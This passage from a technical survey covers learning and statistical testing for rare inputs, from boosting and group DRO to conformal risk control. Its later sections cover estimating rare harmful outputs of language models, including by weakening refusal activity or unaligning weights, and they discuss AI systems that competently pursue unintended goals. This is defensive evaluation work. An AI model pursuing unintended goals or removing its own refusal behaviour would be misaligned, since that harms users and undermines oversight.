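Bressan and colleagues work out what "slightly better than guessing" means when the two kinds of mistake have different costs, a and b. If a learner guarantees an expected cost below ab/(a + b) for every distribution, boosting can reduce the cost to any level above zero. A biased coin achieves ab/(a + b) without any data, so a guarantee at or above that threshold is worthless. They also show how to combine learners to meet a separate limit on each kind of mistake, such as 10% false positives and 1% false negatives. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) extends this work to weak learners whose guarantees for the two kinds of mistake vary from one distribution to another.

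Reweighting can fail if the learner's guarantee covers only the uniform distribution. Suppose the target is a conjunction of ten conditions on fair-coin attributes, so one input in 1,024 is a yes. A learner can return the rule "always no", which has an error of 0.1%, and still meet any guarantee with ε = 1%. But if errors on yes inputs are weighted so heavily that these inputs make up half of D_c, the same rule has an error of 50% on D_c. Servedio notes that boosting to high accuracy is always possible in distribution-free PAC learning but not in the uniform-distribution version. Even if the bank cares about only one known distribution, the weak learner must succeed on every distribution boosting creates, as Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting*.

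*Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) boosts a weak learner that needs to work only under the uniform distribution, provided that the exclusive-or of several rules in the class is always in the class too. The boosted accuracy is also averaged over the uniform distribution, so the method does not help when errors on rare inputs matter more.

Smooth boosting limits the weight of each example, so the weak learner has to handle only distributions within that limit. It also copes with wrong labels better than AdaBoost, which tends to give mislabeled examples more and more weight. But the limit also restricts the weight of a rare group. If no example's weight can grow more than a hundredfold, a group that makes up 0.1% of the sample never carries more than 10% of the weight, and a weak learner with 60% accuracy could be wrong about the whole group in every round. Smooth boosting can also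 need more data. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues prove that if the weak learner is right 50% + γ of the time, smooth boosting may need on the order of 1/γ² times as many examples as the weak learner, up to logarithmic factors. For distribution-free learning the factor is only 1/γ.

### Average loss and maximal loss

Most training methods minimise the average loss over the training examples, whereas AdaBoost in effect minimises the largest loss on any one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, asked when this difference matters. If rare examples make up 0.1% of the sample, a rule with an average training error of 0.1% can be wrong about all of them. With yes/no labels, a maximal loss below 1 means that the rule makes no training errors, even on the rare examples.

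Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler defend reducing the training error far below d/m, where d is the VC dimension and m is the sample size. The usual objection is that this wastes effort, because the bound on error for new inputs is of order d/m anyway. They reply that this bound is often too loose, and they describe a situation in which a few rare examples make a large difference.

In their model, typical inputs follow a distribution D₁ and rare inputs follow D₂. A training example comes from D₂ with a small probability λ₂. The learner needs an error of at most ε on both distributions. The naive approach is to collect on the order of d/(λ₂ε) examples, so that about d/ε of them are rare. Their theorem shows that a consistent rule succeeds with only on the order of

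(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε + (d₁ ln(1/c) + ln(1/δ))/(cλ₂)

examples. Here d₁ is the VC dimension of the rules in H that have an error of at most ε on typical inputs. The number c describes a gap: each of those rules has an error on rare inputs that is either at most ε or above c.

The two terms correspond to two stages of the argument. With enough typical examples, every consistent rule is accurate on D₁, which leaves only the smaller class, with VC dimension d₁. Any rule in this class that fails on rare inputs has error above c on them, and on the order of d₁/c rare examples are enough to eliminate all such rules. Finding each rare example takes 1/λ₂ draws on average.

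As an invented illustration, let d = 1,000, ε = 1%, δ = 5% and λ₂ = 0.1%. The figures below ignore constant factors.

| Assumption | Examples needed | Rare examples among them |
|---|---|---|
| Naive formula | 100 million | 100,000 |
| A gap only (d₁ = 1,000, c = 1/8) | 17 million | 17,000 |
| A smaller class only (d₁ = 10, c = 1%) | 5.4 million | 5,400 |
| Both (d₁ = 10, c = 1/8) | 650,000 | 650 |

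Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler illustrate the gap with face detection. A learner can find out from typical images what eyes, noses and mouths look like, but not which of these a face must have. A watermelon can have the right shape and something like eyes, but no nose or mouth. Suppose that each remaining rule requires some or all of four features, that a face must have all four, and that each rare image lacks one of them. If each feature is the missing one in at least an eighth of rare images, every wrong rule has an error of at least 1/8 on them, so c = 1/8. About 33 rare images will then include all four cases with 95% confidence, which leaves only the correct rule.

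The theorem offers no such saving in the 1,001-type example. The labels of common and rare types are unrelated, so typical examples eliminate no labelling of the rare types. There is also no gap, because a rule can be wrong about any number of the 1,000 rare types. The bank will usually not know d₁ or c, because they depend on the target and on both distributions. The theorem therefore explains how a few rare examples can be enough, but it rarely gives the bank a sample size.

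To find a consistent rule, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler designed an algorithm that, with equal probability, either picks a training example uniformly or favours examples on which the rule has recently had a high loss. In 2016 they tested it on about 274,000 small image crops, training a network with 710,642 weights to tell faces from other things. After 27 epochs (passes through the data), the network had a test error of 0.14%. With ordinary training on the average loss, the test error was still 0.35% after 14,000 epochs. Once the error is as low as 0.13%, the network misclassifies only one example in 769, so uniform sampling mostly picks examples that the network already classifies correctly.

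The experiment favoured the method because Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had removed every image that an earlier network got wrong, which left almost no outliers. They also measured average test error rather than error on rare images alone. The main finding was about speed, and that finding matters less for networks large enough to fit all their training data under either objective.

### Training on the worst group

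Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a set of possible input distributions. If the bank does not know which groups matter, the set can include every group that makes up at least a share α of the data. The learner then minimises the average loss on the worst α of the examples, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, CVaR equals error/α, capped at 100%, which is the ε/p ceiling from earlier. A rule that minimises the ordinary error therefore also minimises CVaR. The two objectives differ only when the loss is graded, for example by how confident a wrong prediction was.

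If the bank can name the groups, it can use group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss among them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three tasks with misleading correlations. In Waterbirds, a network tells waterbirds from landbirds, but only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, it predicts hair colour, and 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually go with contradictions.

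| Task and training | Average accuracy: ordinary → group DRO | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary → group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full training | 97.3% → 97.4% | 60.0% → 76.9% |
| CelebA, full training | 94.8% → 94.7% | 41.1% → 41.1% |
| MultiNLI, full training | 82.5% → 82.0% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% → 93.2% | 6.7% → 86.0% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% → 91.8% | 25.0% → 88.3% |
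| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8% → 81.4% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

With full training, the networks fitted almost every training example. A network with zero training loss minimises both average loss and worst-group loss, so group DRO had little left to improve. The failures came from poor generalisation within small groups. Early stopping prevented a perfect fit, so fitting some groups better meant fitting others worse. Ordinary training then had low accuracy on the small groups, while group DRO improved their accuracy but lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

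Even when training weights errors on rare inputs more heavily, a small group's test accuracy can fall well short of its training accuracy. In one Waterbirds model that Sagawa and colleagues trained with group DRO, test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. They therefore proposed adding a penalty proportional to 1/√n to the loss of a group with n examples.

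Upweighting a small group has the same weakness, because a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites later work by Sagawa and colleagues in which upweighting the minority failed for networks that could fit all their data, while discarding part of the majority worked. Discarding data can reduce accuracy elsewhere. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that retraining only a network's last layer generally kept average accuracy close to that of ordinary training. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training and validation example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. A bank can't use it for a rare group that nobody has identified.

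Researchers now apply these methods to the later stages of training language models, in which the data come from many sources. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the source with the worst results changed between 20 and 41 times per 1,000 training steps on average, depending on the type of training. Their method adds a margin to each source's recent loss and chooses the source with the highest total. The margin grows while a source goes unsampled. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

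In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. They correct for group size so that common problems do not outweigh rare, difficult ones. Giving more weight to difficult groups raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13%. Because the groups are based on difficulty, a rare problem benefits only if it is in the training set and the model often fails to solve it.

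### Outliers and wrong labels

Mislabelled examples also have high losses, so a method that concentrates on the highest-loss examples cannot distinguish them from rare, correctly labelled ones. If 1% of labels are wrong and the rare group makes up 0.1% of the data, mislabelled examples outnumber the group's examples by ten to one.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two versions of DRO had lower and much less stable accuracy than ordinary training, on average and for the worst of four demographic groups. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly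 worse, but DRO again became much worse.

As a remedy, Zhai and colleagues ignore a fixed share of the highest losses in each batch and apply DRO to the rest. This improved results on COMPAS, but it risks discarding rare inputs too. If the bank drops the 1% of examples with the highest losses and a rare group makes up 0.1%, it may drop the entire group. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler accept that rare examples cannot help if outliers outnumber them. One of their remedies is to train on a random subsample small enough to contain no outliers. Their worked example has at least a 97% chance of success, but the bank needs about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier.

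Checking labels may be more effective than filtering. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set of examples with group labels to weight the others. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the data without group labels were wrong. The paper therefore recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the small set. Theoretical guarantees under arbitrary label noise are still narrow. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) proves one for a single artificial neuron, with a worst-group loss within a constant factor of the best possible.

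### Sampling from several distributions

Multi-distribution learning is the study of how much data a learner needs to do well on the worst of k distributions. The learner can request examples from any of them, instead of only receiving draws from D. If one distribution covers large business loans, the learner can request more of those loans, so the number of examples it needs does not depend on how rare they are, though the bank still has to find them.

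Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) give the current bounds in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs on the order of (d + k)/ε examples in total in the realizable case and (d + k)/ε² in the agnostic case. With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, the realizable case takes 110,000 examples, compared with 10 million if each distribution is learned separately.

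The saving comes from sharing examples. In the realizable case, the learner can proceed as follows.

1. Train one rule on an even mixture of all k distributions until its average error is at most ε/2. Its error can then be above ε on at most half of them.
2. Test the rule on each distribution, which takes on the order of 1/ε examples each, and keep it for those where it does well.
3. Repeat with the remaining distributions. For k = 100, this takes at most seven rounds.

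This gives different distributions different rules, so the bank has to know which distribution a customer belongs to. A single rule for all of them is harder to find in the agnostic case. Two 2023 papers, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, settled how many examples this takes, up to small factors, after the question was posed as an open problem at a conference earlier that year. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) describes most agnostic methods as a game in which one player chooses a rule and the other chooses a mixture of distributions on which that rule does badly. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023), all the fast methods at the time the problem was posed returned either a majority vote or a rule chosen at random. A random choice can meet a limit on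 average error and still sometimes select a rule that fails on a group where errors cost more.

Label noise removes much of the saving. Suppose that the same rule is best for every distribution but a quarter of labels are wrong at random. With one distribution, the sample size still grows only as 1/ε. With k distributions, Hanashiro and colleagues prove that it is at least on the order of

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε).

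In the example above, this is 1.1 million examples, ten times the noise-free figure. The learner has to check that its rule is good enough on each distribution, and telling an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The only alternative to checking a distribution is to learn it separately.

Minimising the worst error also works poorly when one group has noisier labels than the others. If 30% of the labels in one group are random mistakes, no rule can reduce the highest error below 30%. A rule can then be wrong up to 30% of the time in every other group without making the objective worse. The learner can instead try to match the lowest possible error in each group, but Hanashiro and colleagues show that when those errors are unknown, the lower bound on the number of examples rises by a further k√d/ε, or about 316,000 here.

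### When one failure is irreversible

All these objectives still average over either a cost-weighted distribution or the inputs within a group. That makes sense if the bank can absorb occasional losses. If a single failure is irreversible, the relevant quantity is the chance of never failing. A system that fails once in a million decisions has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making ten million independent decisions without failing. Raising that chance to 99% requires a failure rate of about one in a billion. By the finite-class formula, guaranteeing that rate for conjunctions over 20 attributes would take about 25 billion examples, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the distribution changed.

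Some AI safety researchers argue on these grounds that average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful systems, which could do irreversible damage quickly. They would tolerate errors from a system confused by a new situation, but they want to rule out, in every situation, failures in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. This requirement is narrower than accuracy, and an overseer more capable than the system might be able to recognise violations.

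Random examples cannot establish such a guarantee, so the proposals rely on other kinds of evidence:

- Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe and trains the system on them. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, however, the search will stop long before it has found them all.
- Verification tries to prove that no input causes a catastrophe. Such proofs are very hard for large networks, and someone first has to define a catastrophe precisely.
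- Transparency examines the system's internal workings. Training can make a system competent only through processes that affect its behaviour on training inputs. The processes behind a competent but harmful failure should therefore be active on those inputs too, where researchers could find them before the failure occurs.

Critics reply that none of these approaches provides a guarantee. An adversary would have to find every kind of failure, and it is hard to know whether it has. Nobody can fully specify what people want. Using a slow but trusted model as the specification might help, but verification could require far more queries to that model than training does. Transparency may reveal some dangers without showing that there are no others. Supporters concede that all three approaches are difficult, and that failing to solve the problem would cast doubt on whether machine learning can be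 made safe at all. But they argue that verification may add little overhead if satisfying the property is easy compared with doing the task itself.

The 1,001-type example shows how large that difference can be. Getting every label right takes about 99,000 draws, but a learner that declines to answer for unseen types is never wrong, however few draws it has had. A programmer can confirm that it is never wrong by reading the code. A neural network has no table of stored labels to inspect, so its developers would have to find a property that rules out catastrophic failures and prove that the network has it.

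## Testing whether performance on rare inputs is good enough

A test set consists of labelled examples that were not used in training. The rule is fixed before testing starts, so the learner cannot pick a bad rule that happens to fit the test set, and the error bound does not depend on the hypothesis class. A bank can therefore get a distribution-free guarantee even for a network whose hypothesis class is far too rich for a useful training bound.

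### The rule of three

Suppose that a rule has an unknown error q and gets all n independent test cases from D right.

1. As in the finite-class proof, the chance of this is at most e^(−qn).
2. If q is 3/n or more, this chance is at most e^(−3), or just under 5%.
3. A bank that concludes "the error is below 3/n" whenever it sees no failures will therefore be wrong for at most 5% of test sets, whatever the distribution and whatever the rule.

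The rule of three is the finite-class bound applied to a class with only one rule, so 60 test cases are enough to bound the error at 5%, compared with 500 training examples for conjunctions over 20 attributes.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. Showing that the error is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests with no failures, 475 with one or 630 with two. The bank has to choose the number of tests in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good.

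A good rule can also fail. A rule with a true error of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests, and one with a true error of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A larger test that allows a few failures is better at telling good rules from bad ones.

### The cost of random testing

The rule of three also applies separately to the test cases that fall in a region, so showing that the error there is below 1% takes about 300 cases from that region. If the region has probability p, collecting them takes about 300/p random draws.

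| Probability of the region | Random draws needed for 300 cases | Expected cases among 10,000 draws | Upper limit on error in the region if that many cases all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 30,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 3 million | 1 | 95% |

The bank could instead bound the overall error and use the ε/p conversion. For a region with probability 0.01%, the overall error would have to be below one in a million, and confirming that also takes about 3 million tests. But the rule must pass every one of them, while mistakes elsewhere don't count when testing the region alone.

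### Sampling the region directly

If the bank can pick out members of the region before it knows their labels, 300 labelled cases are enough no matter how rare the region is. The bank must draw these cases with the same relative frequencies they have in D. If a tester invents the cases or picks convenient ones, the limit applies to the tester's distribution instead.

The bank can bound the error within the region without knowing the region's probability. It needs that probability for stratified testing, which divides the inputs into regions, tests each one separately, and adds up the error rates weighted by the regions' probabilities. A tester can also change the frequencies of individual inputs and correct for this with importance weighting, as Wu and Hilton do in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), but this requires the density ratio between D and the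 test distribution for every input tested.

In the 1,001-type example, suppose the learner tosses its coin once for each unseen type and keeps the answer. One test of the common type shows whether the rule is right about it. If the bank spends 999 more tests on random rare types, its estimate of the overall error is typically off by 0.12 percentage points. With 1,000 random draws from D, the estimate is typically off by 0.42 points, so random sampling would need about 12 times as many tests to match the precision of stratifying. If the rare types make up 20% of inputs instead of the assumed 10%, the stratified estimate of the overall error is half the true value, but the estimate of the error on rare types is still valid.

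Testing each rare type once takes 1,000 tests and finds every mistake. Drawing inputs at random would take about 30,000 tests just to have a 95% chance of including one particular rare type.

### Controlling the average loss

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction from intervals to other kinds of loss. The method adjusts a system until its average loss is low enough. Suppose the bank's model refers an application to a loan officer whenever its confidence is below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the model decides by itself and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold never increases the loss.

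1. Run the model on n labelled calibration examples and add up the losses at each threshold.
2. Add one imaginary example with the largest possible loss, B.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the total, divided by n + 1, is at most the target α.

With 999 examples, B = 1 and a target of 1%, the model may make at most nine mistakes on the calibration set.

The proof treats the next application as one more example, equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If the bank knew the loss on that application, it could choose a threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 examples at or below α, and the expected loss on the new one would then be at most α. The imaginary loss is at least as large as the real one, so the threshold it gives is at least as cautious.

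The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next input is at most α, averaged over calibration samples as well as new inputs from the same distribution. A particular calibration sample may lead to a higher loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% target for the share of polyp pixels that a program misses in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so many splits were above the target. The guarantee also requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

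Calibration needs many examples when mistakes are rare but can cause large losses. If the largest loss is 1,000 and the target is 0.05, the bank needs at least 19,999 examples even if it sees no losses at all, because the imaginary example alone adds 1,000 to the total. To protect a particular rare group, the bank also has to calibrate on examples from that group.

### Bounding the worst losses

Other methods bound the whole distribution of losses, including its upper tail. They first sort the n test losses. By the same argument as the rule of three, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of inputs have a loss above the largest one in the test. Similar bounds hold for the second largest loss, the third largest and so on, and their margins do not depend on D.

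In *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, Deng, Zollo and colleagues use limits that hold at all these points at once. Together they give an upper limit on every quantile, such as the loss that 90% of inputs stay below. Averaging the limits over the worst tenth of inputs gives an upper limit on the mean loss for those inputs, the CVaR of the previous section. Adding lower limits lets the method bound the gap between two groups' median losses. Each bound applies to the distribution that supplied the test cases and holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of test sets.

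The choice of margins matters most in the tail. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and all 1,000 test losses are zero. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which allows the same margin at every point, leaves the losses of up to 3.9% of inputs unknown, so the upper limit on the mean loss of the worst 10% is 0.39. A bound based only on the largest loss leaves up to 0.3% unknown, which lowers the limit to 0.03. Deng and colleagues therefore adapt the margins to the quantity the user wants to bound. But with 1,000 tests, no choice of margins gives a useful limit for the worst 0.1% of inputs, because that share is smaller than 3/n, or 0.3%.

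*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies such bounds to prompts, the instructions that developers give a language model. In its example, an organisation has 25 candidate prompts and wants the 80th percentile of a toxicity score to be at most 0.125. The method returns the prompts whose upper bounds meet this target, if there are any. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the validation set, every prompt it returns meets the target on the distribution of user queries. The validation queries must come from that distribution, although an extension handles covariate shift using unlabelled queries from deployment. A limit on the 80th percentile does not restrict how toxic the worst fifth of responses can be, so an organisation that worries about rare responses should choose a measure of the tail.

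### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model usually chooses its words at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. If r(x) is the chance of a harmful response to prompt x, then

overall rate of harm = the sum of D(x) × r(x) over all prompts.

A harmful-response rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, or that one prompt in a million always produces one. Testing a single response to each of 3 million random prompts puts an upper bound on the overall rate in both cases. Sampling one prompt millions of times reveals the first case but almost certainly not the second, since the tester is unlikely to have picked a bad prompt.

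Wu and Hilton studied rarity over inputs. They always took the model's top-ranked next token, so the output was not random, and asked how often random inputs would make a chosen token rank first. The probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To get reference values, they ran small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, while each estimation method could use only about 65,000. The best methods searched for inputs that favoured the chosen token and then reweighted them.

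Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that these searches often fail for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero. An older alternative, which extrapolates from the model's internal activations, tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method also uses activations and was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimates scored better. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. Even the reference values are uncertain, because at a probability of one in a billion they rest on about four occurrences.

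### Estimating the probability of a harmful response

Harmful responses to a fixed prompt can be too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it instead generated 10,000 responses to each request by random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

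To avoid drawing so many samples, they use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model, called the proposal, by weakening the internal activity associated with refusing. They sample k responses from the proposal, and a second model judges which are harmful. The estimate is

(1/k) × the sum, over the harmful responses, of (probability under the original model) / (probability under the proposal).

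Suppose harmful responses have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and ½ under the proposal. On average, 500 samples from the proposal then contain 250 harmful responses, compared with 0.05 from the original. The harmful responses from the proposal have an average weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is still 1 in 10,000. The proposal must be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. It should also closely resemble the original, because otherwise a few responses with very large weights would make the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models and switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

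The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. However, the reference values came from only 10,000 ordinary samples, so a reference of 0.1% is based on ten harmful responses and has a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests with a reference of zero, where ordinary sampling is least useful. Some reported estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and there is no independent check on those.

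*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested rarer events against more reliable references, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method trains the proposal by changing the model's weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Most of the events were appearances of particular tokens, whose true probabilities can be calculated precisely from the model's next-token probabilities, and none were real harms. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method used on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, including training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for a typical event on the smaller model were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check a precise safety limit.

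Yang and colleagues also describe a failure that may not be visible in the samples. If an agent can delete a database in two equally probable ways and the proposal finds only one, repeated estimates will agree closely, but all will be half the true value.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause it at intervals, copy the partial responses that seem to be heading towards harm, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. On three categories of harm with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples per run, the averages of five runs were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But these harms had probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and the average of five runs of ordinary sampling with the same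 budget would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The experiment therefore compares the two methods but doesn't show that either needs fewer samples than ordinary sampling. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the new method's best estimated gain over ordinary sampling was roughly twofold.

All the estimates of real harms depend on the judge's accuracy. If harmful responses occur once in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, about ten of every eleven flagged responses are harmless. If the judge misses half the harmful responses, the estimate is half of what it should be.

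An estimate for one prompt may not hold even for a close paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of rarity. They estimate the chance of a harmful response for each prompt in a small test set, fit a trend to the ten highest values, and extrapolate to the highest value among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of the worst prompt, 34% of forecasts were too low. The method assumes that test prompts and prompts in use come from the same distribution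 and that the trend continues. The forecast will miss a one-in-50,000 prompt that always causes harm if the other prompts give no sign of it.

### Signs of a misleading test

The first thing to check is how many test cases came from the region of concern. If none did, a rule can have a perfect score and still be wrong on every input there.

Repeated use of one test set is harder to detect from the final score. A rule with an error of 1% has a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If a bank tries 20 such rules and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. If the bank chooses its k rules in advance, it can correct for this by replacing the 3 in the rule of three with 3 + ln k. For k = 20, this doubles the number of tests.

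That correction is not enough if the bank uses the test results to improve the rule. In the 1,001-type example, a test of 1,000 random draws exposes about 18 wrong types. If the bank stores the correct labels for those types and repeats the same test, the rule passes every case, and the rule of three seems to limit its error to 0.3%. But the expected error has fallen only from 1.84% to 1.66%, as a fresh test set would show.

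A test may also miss the region of concern entirely because the inputs have shifted or the definition of failure has changed. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, estimates that reused samples aimed at the narrower definition were about 60% too low. Samples from their method remained usable because it draws on the original model throughout.

The bank doesn't need labels to check whether its test set omits some kinds of application. If it finds no omitted kinds among 300 recent applications, then by the rule of three it can be 95% confident that they make up at most 1% of all applications. An omitted kind could still make up 0.5%, and the bank's rule could be wrong about every application of that kind.
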